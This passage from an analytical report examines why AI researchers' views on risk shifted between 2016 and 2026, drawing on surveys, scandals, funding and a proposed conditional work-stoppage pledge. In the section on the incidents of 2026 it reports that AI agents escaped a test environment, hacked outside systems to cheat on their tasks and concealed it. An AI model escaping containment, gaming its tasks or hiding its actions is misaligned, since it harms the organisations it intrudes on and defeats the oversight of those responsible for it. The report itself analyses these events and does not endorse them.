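Some employees may keep working because stopping alone seems pointless. Under the 2026 proposal, they would pledge to stop work on making AI models more capable for at least *K* months, but only if at least *N* employees at every frontier lab signed the same pledge. The proposal doesn't specify *K* or *N*. It suggests including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and the Chinese companies Alibaba and DeepSeek. Participants could take leave, walk out, or go to work but refuse to do anything except safety research.

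A website would verify where signatories worked and keep their names secret until the condition was met. In the meantime, it would publish the number of signatures from each lab without identifying the lab. The idea comes partly from synthetic biologists who agreed to stop their own research on mirror life, hypothetical organisms built from mirror images of natural molecules, because they could not rule out a catastrophe.

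The pledge would remove the risk of being the only person to stop, but people could still lose their jobs, visas or income. Requiring enough signatures at every lab would also make a stoppage unlikely. If each of the seven labs independently had a 50% chance of reaching *N*, the chance that all seven did would be 0.5⁷, or less than 1%. In practice the chances are linked, since news of support at one lab might encourage people at another. But employees in China could face government scrutiny as well as dismissal, and American employees might refuse to stop if their Chinese competitors carried on.

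According to the proposal, there is probably no risk-free way to verify a work email address, so employees would have to trust the website with a secret that could get them fired. One reader objected that progress may depend more on computing power than on researchers, in which case a stoppage would delay the labs less than its supporters hope.

Before creating the website, the organisers would survey lab employees about which version of the pledge they would sign, if any, and what would prevent them. If they also asked who would stop work alone, the difference between that number and the number willing to sign would indicate how much inaction comes from feeling powerless. But a conditional promise is still only an intention, and signing in secret carries little risk until the condition is met. According to the proposal, a low number of signatures could strengthen the case for government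 action by showing that researchers are reluctant to act, but it might only show that they didn't trust the website.

### Following people over time

Selling and Strimling (2026) argue in *Shaping AI from within* that the role of AI developers in regulating their own field is underexplored. The surveys by Doteveryone, CSET and Miklian and Hoelscher each questioned people only once, so they can't show whether concern came before behaviour. To find out, researchers would need to measure attitudes first and then follow people's careers.

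It matters whether attitudes are measured before or after behaviour, because a job can change what someone believes. CSET's respondents were more positive about defence projects if they had worked on one. They may have chosen the work because they already approved of it, or come to approve of it by doing it. An engineer who is uneasy about a project but can't afford to leave might gradually stop worrying. A survey taken afterwards would show that the engineer's attitude matched their behaviour, even though their original concern had not predicted what they did.

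Gates's interviews came closer to such a study because they included a follow-up five or six months later. But participants reported their own changes, and the interval was too short to show much about careers.

A better study would ask people, soon after they joined a company, what concerned them and what they would do in particular situations. It would also record their savings, visa status and seniority, since a worried person with no savings may behave just like someone who isn't worried. The researchers could then track job changes through public profiles and interview people who left. If 5% of less worried employees and 10% of more worried ones quit for ethical reasons within two years, the study would need about 430 people in each group to have an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference. Several frontier labs are large enough to supply them, but employees would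 have to trust the researchers with answers that could damage their careers.

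## What caused the changes

Nobody has followed practitioners closely enough to establish why their views changed, but the order of events rules out some explanations. Support for safety research had grown before ChatGPT, so ChatGPT can't have caused that growth. Forecasts of human-level AI changed after ChatGPT's release, too quickly for newcomers to the field to explain much of the shift. The alarm of 2026 is harder to explain, because a loss of control over AI agents, large advances in capability and a widely publicised resignation all happened within a few months.

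### Changed minds and changed membership

The average opinion in a field can shift because people change their minds, or because people who join think differently from those who stay or leave. Let *S*₀ and *S*₁ be the average opinion, before and after, of the people who stay. Newcomers make up a share *j* of the later field and have an average opinion of *J*. People who leave made up a share *d* of the earlier field and had an average of *D*. Then

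change in the average = (*S*₁ − *S*₀) + *j* × (*J* − *S*₁) + *d* × (*S*₀ − *D*)

Only *S*₁ − *S*₀ comes from people changing their minds. Take an invented field in which support for some policy rises from 50% to 70%. Of the original members, 20% leave, and 42% of the leavers supported the policy, compared with 52% of those who stay. Support among the stayers then rises to 58%. Newcomers make up 60% of the later field, and 78% of them support the policy. The change is

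(58 − 52) + 0.6 × (78 − 58) + 0.2 × (52 − 42) = 6 + 12 + 2 = 20 points

The totals shifted by 20 points, but only 6 of those points came from practitioners changing their minds.

Repeated cross-sections such as ESPAI provide only totals, but ESPAI's figures on experience allow a rough estimate of how much newcomers affect them. In 2023, 58% of all respondents gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance, compared with 54% of those with at least five years in their area, so newer people raised the share by about 4 points. Concern may not have risen by that much over five years, however. If people always start out worried and become less so with experience, newcomers will raise the share in every survey, but it will stay the same from one survey to the next.

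Concern may also be falling because a wider range of people are joining the field. In an online discussion of leogao's informal poll about AGI at NeurIPS, one commenter wondered whether the conference now had "way more random attendees".

The formula separates changes of mind from changes in the field's membership, but it doesn't identify the cause of either. If ChatGPT frightened a professor and also drew a frightened student into the field, the professor would count as a changed mind and the student as changed membership, even though ChatGPT caused both.

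### The order of events

The table lists the main events and the survey results before and after them. The figures come from ESPAI and from Zhang's 2019 survey, except the last, which Sandle reported.

| Period | Events | What moved | What did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016–2019 | Biased risk scores, Gender Shades, Cambridge Analytica | Support for more safety research: 49% to 68% | Median chance of an extremely good outcome: 20% |
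| 2019–2022 | Google's dismissal of Timnit Gebru, GPT-3 | Median chance of an extremely good outcome: 20% to 10% | Support for more safety research: 68% |
| 2022–2023 | ChatGPT, warnings by Hinton and Bengio | Even chance of high-level machine intelligence: 2060 to 2047 | Median chance of an extremely bad outcome: 5% |
| 2023–2026 | Intrusions by AI agents, GPT-6 Astra | Share favouring a slower pace: 35% to more than half | No comparable figures |

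Differences in wording may explain part of the increases in support for safety research and for a slower pace.

The 2019 survey also makes it less likely that support for safety research grew because researchers increasingly feared extinction. Grace and colleagues report that the survey's median respondent gave an extremely bad outcome a 2% chance, compared with 5% in ESPAI's 2016 round. The fall may mean little, since both are small round numbers, but growing fear should have raised the estimate, and there is no sign of a rise.

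The median chance that researchers gave to an extremely good outcome halved between 2019 and 2022, before ChatGPT was released. Many things happened in those three years, including a pandemic, and no survey asked researchers why they had become less hopeful.

### Scandals before ChatGPT

In May 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported on COMPAS, a program that American courts used to predict whether defendants would reoffend. Among defendants who did not reoffend, the program had rated Black people as higher-risk almost twice as often as white people. In *Gender Shades* (2018), Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three commercial programs that classify people's gender from photographs. The programs were wrong for up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women but for no more than 0.8% of lighter-skinned men. In March 2018 newspapers revealed that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy,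 had obtained data on tens of millions of Facebook users without their consent. That month a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona.

These events could explain the early growth in support for safety research, because the timing fits. They also match researchers' concerns in 2019, when Zhang's respondents rated bias in criminal justice, the safety of self-driving vehicles and data privacy among the five most important issues. Facebook was the American company they trusted least. But nobody had asked the same questions before the scandals, so researchers may already have had these concerns. Google staff were also protesting against Project Maven in 2018, which gave researchers another reason to think about the uses of their work.

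The evidence from companies is more direct. Nearly all the ethics owners whom Metcalf's team interviewed said outside pressure was a main reason their jobs existed, and some of Rakova's interviewees won arguments by asking what would happen if ProPublica found out. Scandals evidently helped create ethics jobs and gave staff a way to persuade managers, but they had much less effect on what researchers published. Only two of the 100 influential papers that Birhane's team read, some of them from 2018 and 2019, mentioned possible harm, and most authors began discussing it only when NeurIPS required them to.

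Google's dismissal of Gebru in December 2020 followed a dispute over a paper about the risks of large language models. The company said it had accepted her resignation. No survey measured practitioners' opinions shortly before and after she left, and the share of conference papers on ethics stayed between 5% and 7% in the following years. Some practitioners later mentioned her case when explaining why speaking up was risky. The dismissal may therefore have made practitioners more worried about their employers and less willing to say so.

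### ChatGPT and the expected date

ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, between ESPAI's second and third rounds, and the forecast date for an even chance of high-level machine intelligence moved from 2060 to 2047. Newcomers to the field can't explain much of this shift. If a quarter of the 2023 respondents had joined since the previous survey and everyone else still expected 2060, the newcomers' dates would have had to average 13 / 0.25 = 52 years earlier, or 2008, which had already passed. This calculation is rough because the published date is not a simple average of people's dates, but most of the shift must have come from people already in the field.

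It is harder to show that ChatGPT changed researchers' minds, since GPT-4, two famous open letters and the first government proposals to regulate advanced AI came in the same 14 months. One change in ESPAI's forecasts suggests that researchers were responding to the technology. Compared with 2016, respondents in 2022 and 2023 expected machines to take longer to replace surgeons, truck drivers and shop workers, but to replace AI researchers sooner. Language models had become good at writing code and text, which is much of a researcher's job but little of a truck driver's. But the forecast for AI researchers had already moved earlier in the 2022 survey, before ChatGPT's release, so ChatGPT at most continued progress they had already noticed.

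Other beliefs about progress changed little. In 2016, 67% of respondents said their own area had advanced faster in the second half of their time in it than in the first. The share was 56% in 2022 and 60% in 2023. Researchers also did not become much more likely to expect an intelligence explosion. In all three rounds, the median respondent gave a 20% chance that technological progress would speed up dramatically within two years of high-level machine intelligence. ChatGPT apparently persuaded researchers that human-level AI was closer without changing what they expected to happen after it arrived.

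Forecasts outside the profession have moved even earlier since ESPAI's last published round. Grace and colleagues note that between 2023 and 2025, the median date for artificial general intelligence on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, moved from 2039 to 2031. If practitioners reacted to the same advances, their forecasts have probably moved earlier too.

### Hinton and Bengio

In May 2023 Geoffrey Hinton, whose work on neural networks helped create modern AI, left Google and began warning about its dangers. He told *The New York Times* that he had once thought machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away or more, but no longer believed this. Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of the field, signed the pause letter in March 2023 and began writing about catastrophic risks.

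Both men had signed the January 2015 letter on making AI beneficial. People often call their later shifts reversals, but they mainly changed their minds about how soon to expect the danger. Hinton explained that recent systems had surprised him, so advances in capability partly caused his warning. If that warning then worried other researchers, ChatGPT and similar systems would still have been part of the cause.

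There is little sign that conference authors became more worried. ESPAI's median estimate of the risk was the same in October 2023, five months after Hinton left Google, as the year before. Grace and colleagues also cite a 2023 survey of 216 computer science professors, in which 72% were somewhat or extremely optimistic about where AI would end up and 17% were pessimistic. There is no earlier survey to compare it with.

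Hinton's and Bengio's warnings may have changed what researchers said in public more than what they believed. A professor who privately feared a catastrophe in 2021 risked looking like a crank by saying so. After Hinton and Bengio spoke out, the same professor could sign the extinction statement alongside them. An anonymous survey wouldn't detect this change, because the professor could already answer honestly. This would explain why researchers voiced more alarm in public while survey estimates stayed flat. But the same pattern would appear if journalists had started calling the researchers who were already worried.

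### Funding and new institutions

Funding changed who worked in the field by paying people to enter it. Elon Musk gave $10 million for research grants in 2015, and much larger sums followed from Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) and, briefly, the FTX Future Fund. Fellowships, safety institutes and the frontier labs' own safety teams then gave people worried about AI's risks somewhere to work.

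Recruitment of this kind is too small to explain the growth in support for safety research between 2016 and 2022. Suppose that no existing researcher changed their mind, that the people who left had typical views, and that every recruit wanted more safety research. To raise support from 49% to 68%, recruits would have needed to make up

(68 − 49) / (100 − 49) = 37%

of all authors at the conferences. In 2020, safety papers were 0.5% of the total at the ten conferences that Silva and Oduro studied. Funders could still have influenced established researchers through workshops and grants, but they can't have produced most of the change by bringing in believers.

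Funding is a more plausible explanation for the growth in safety papers, though the timing doesn't fit well. FTX went bankrupt in November 2022, the month ChatGPT was released, and its fund stopped making grants. Yet the share of papers on safety rose from 1.5% in 2023 to 4.0% in 2024. Money was still available from other funders and from companies, which pay for their own research, but the spread of language models had also given researchers something new to test.

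### The incidents of 2026

In the summer of 2026, a group of OpenAI's agents broke out of the company's test environment and hacked Hugging Face. According to Martin's *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, a Council on Foreign Relations analysis, the agents did this to cheat on their assigned tasks, and hid what they were doing. Safety researchers had predicted such behaviour for years. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that agents operated by Anthropic and Meta also intruded on other organisations' systems.

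The hack had some immediate effects. OpenAI paused parts of its frontier model development, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, and more than a thousand lab employees signed *Pacing the Frontier* soon after the company disclosed the hack. But OpenAI still released GPT-6 Astra in early September. A few days later, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that "no lab has solved alignment and monitoring to a sufficient degree" to continue at full speed for much longer.

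Observers disagree about how much of the alarm the hack caused. Martin lists three influences on public opinion: first the hack, then evidence that people had tried to use Claude for research that could help them make biological weapons, and then the cumulative effect of warnings and everyday experience. In July Axios had instead attributed the momentum for a slowdown to a summer of "extraordinary yet unsettling leaps in capabilities". Some signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* gave the same reason. Stephanie Chan, who had worked in AI for a decade, wrote of being "surprised again and again at how rapidly the technology advances". Dawn Song cited tests in which AI agents found and exploited weaknesses in real software.

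The events of September are just as hard to separate. On the 8th, the day Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had solved a Millennium Prize problem in mathematics. *The AI Tipping Point* (Perrigo, 2026) credits Coxon's resignation with drawing attention to AI safety. On the 12th, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slower pace, and leaders of OpenAI, Google and xAI agreed within a day. An engineer who became more worried that week could have been reacting to any of these events.

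Some of the worry predated the hack. A year earlier, 20 of the 25 researchers in Field's interviews had named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks. The hack may still have spread this concern to more people and made it easier to express.

The survey evidence is too sparse to show how far opinion moved. In the summer of 2024, Tech Brew reports, four in ten of the researchers in O'Donovan's survey thought AI should not be developed as quickly as possible, and 29% thought it should. That is a useful baseline, but it predates the hack by two years. The majority for slowing or stopping frontier development that Sandle reported in November 2026 could have formed at any time since the 2024 survey. Monthly surveys of a few hundred researchers, using the same question, would have shown whether support for slowing or stopping jumped in July or September or had been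 rising steadily since 2024.

Public opinion may also have influenced practitioners. Hendrix reports that in five national polls in 2026, between 55% and 77% of American adults said AI was moving too fast or should slow down. Researchers read the same news as the public and talk to worried relatives. But researchers could equally have influenced the public, since much of that news was about researchers' warnings.

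### Whether arguments change minds

Surveying the same people twice avoids the problem of changing membership. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares people's answers before and after a talk and discussion at Harvard on 11 March 2026. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke for about 13 minutes about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his book with Eliezer Yudkowsky. The physicist Greg Kestin then raised objections in a 35-minute conversation with him, before the audience asked questions.

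About 180 people attended, and 89 completed both questionnaires. They estimated the chance that AI would cause extinction or a similarly severe loss of human power if companies went largely unimpeded, by choosing one of seven ranges. The average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Fifty-four people did not change their answer, 29 raised it and six lowered it.

| Knew the arguments beforehand | People | Raised estimate | Lowered estimate | Average change |
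|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| Moderately | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| At expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

The study had no control group, so its results can't separate the effect of the arguments from the effects of sitting in a room full of worried people or answering the same question twice. The speaker was one of the study's two authors. Another 40 people answered before the event but not after it. If none of them changed their minds, the average rise among everyone who answered beforehand would be 4.4 points instead of 6.4. Nobody checked whether the effect lasted.

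It is also a poor guide to practitioners. Only eight of the 89 were faculty or academic researchers in any subject. The audience had chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title, and its estimates were already far above the 5% median in ESPAI, whose respondents had answered a similar question that did not assume companies would go unimpeded.

People who knew little about the subject changed their views most, and none of the ten self-described experts became more worried. If practitioners respond in the same way, the arguments should have most effect on people hearing them for the first time, and less as the whole profession becomes familiar with them. In Gates's interviews in early 2022, 41% of the researchers asked said they had changed their mind about something. Many had probably never discussed the subject at length before. Field's later experiment with short readings found no clear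 effect, and by then most people in AI had heard some version of the case. Familiarity is only one possible reason for the contrast, however, because the interviews and the readings were such different formats.

### Forces against concern

Competition discourages people from acting on their concern, but it may not reduce that concern. Martin describes the labs as caught in a prisoner's dilemma. Each might prefer everyone slowing down to everyone racing, but each continues whatever it expects the others to do, because continuing lets it take the lead if its rivals slow down and keep up if they race. The signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* cited this pressure as a reason for wanting government help, so competition was a further concern for them.

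A company's public statements can also differ from its lobbying. After the September warnings, New York legislator Alex Bores pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits in Massachusetts and other states, according to Axios. OpenAI responds that it is working on safeguards that governments do not yet require.

Pay gives people a reason to think their work is safe. Martin reports that Anthropic and OpenAI were preparing to sell shares to the public at valuations of more than a trillion dollars each. At a trillion dollars, an employee's 0.001% stake would be worth $10 million. AI companies' share prices fell after Amodei and his rivals called for a slowdown, so people with large stakes in the industry could lose money if their warnings were taken seriously. If money strongly reduced concern, company researchers should give lower risk estimates than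 academics, who usually earn much less. In ESPAI, the two groups gave the same median estimate, but frontier lab staff, who have the most money at stake, were only a small part of the company group.

Closing company ethics teams may have shifted opinion inside companies even if no one changed their mind. When Microsoft and Meta closed such teams in 2023, some of the staff who thought most about harm lost their jobs or moved to other work. If 2% of a company's staff leave, and all of them think its products need more scrutiny, compared with half of those who remain, the share who think so falls only from 51% to 50%. But the company loses the people most likely to raise a problem and to know what to do about it.

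Political pressure grew as the labs became more alarmed. In 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, and the American institute also dropped "safety" from its name. In September 2026, when the labs' leaders were asking for restraint, Donald Trump told reporters that "whoever wins AI, wins", according to Hendrix. His treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the United States could not pause because China would not. An engineer who accepts that argument can fear the technology and still think slowing down would be worse. Government threats have not always kept staff quiet, though. When the US government punished Anthropic in early 2026 for refusing some military uses, hundreds of employees at Google and OpenAI publicly sided with Anthropic.
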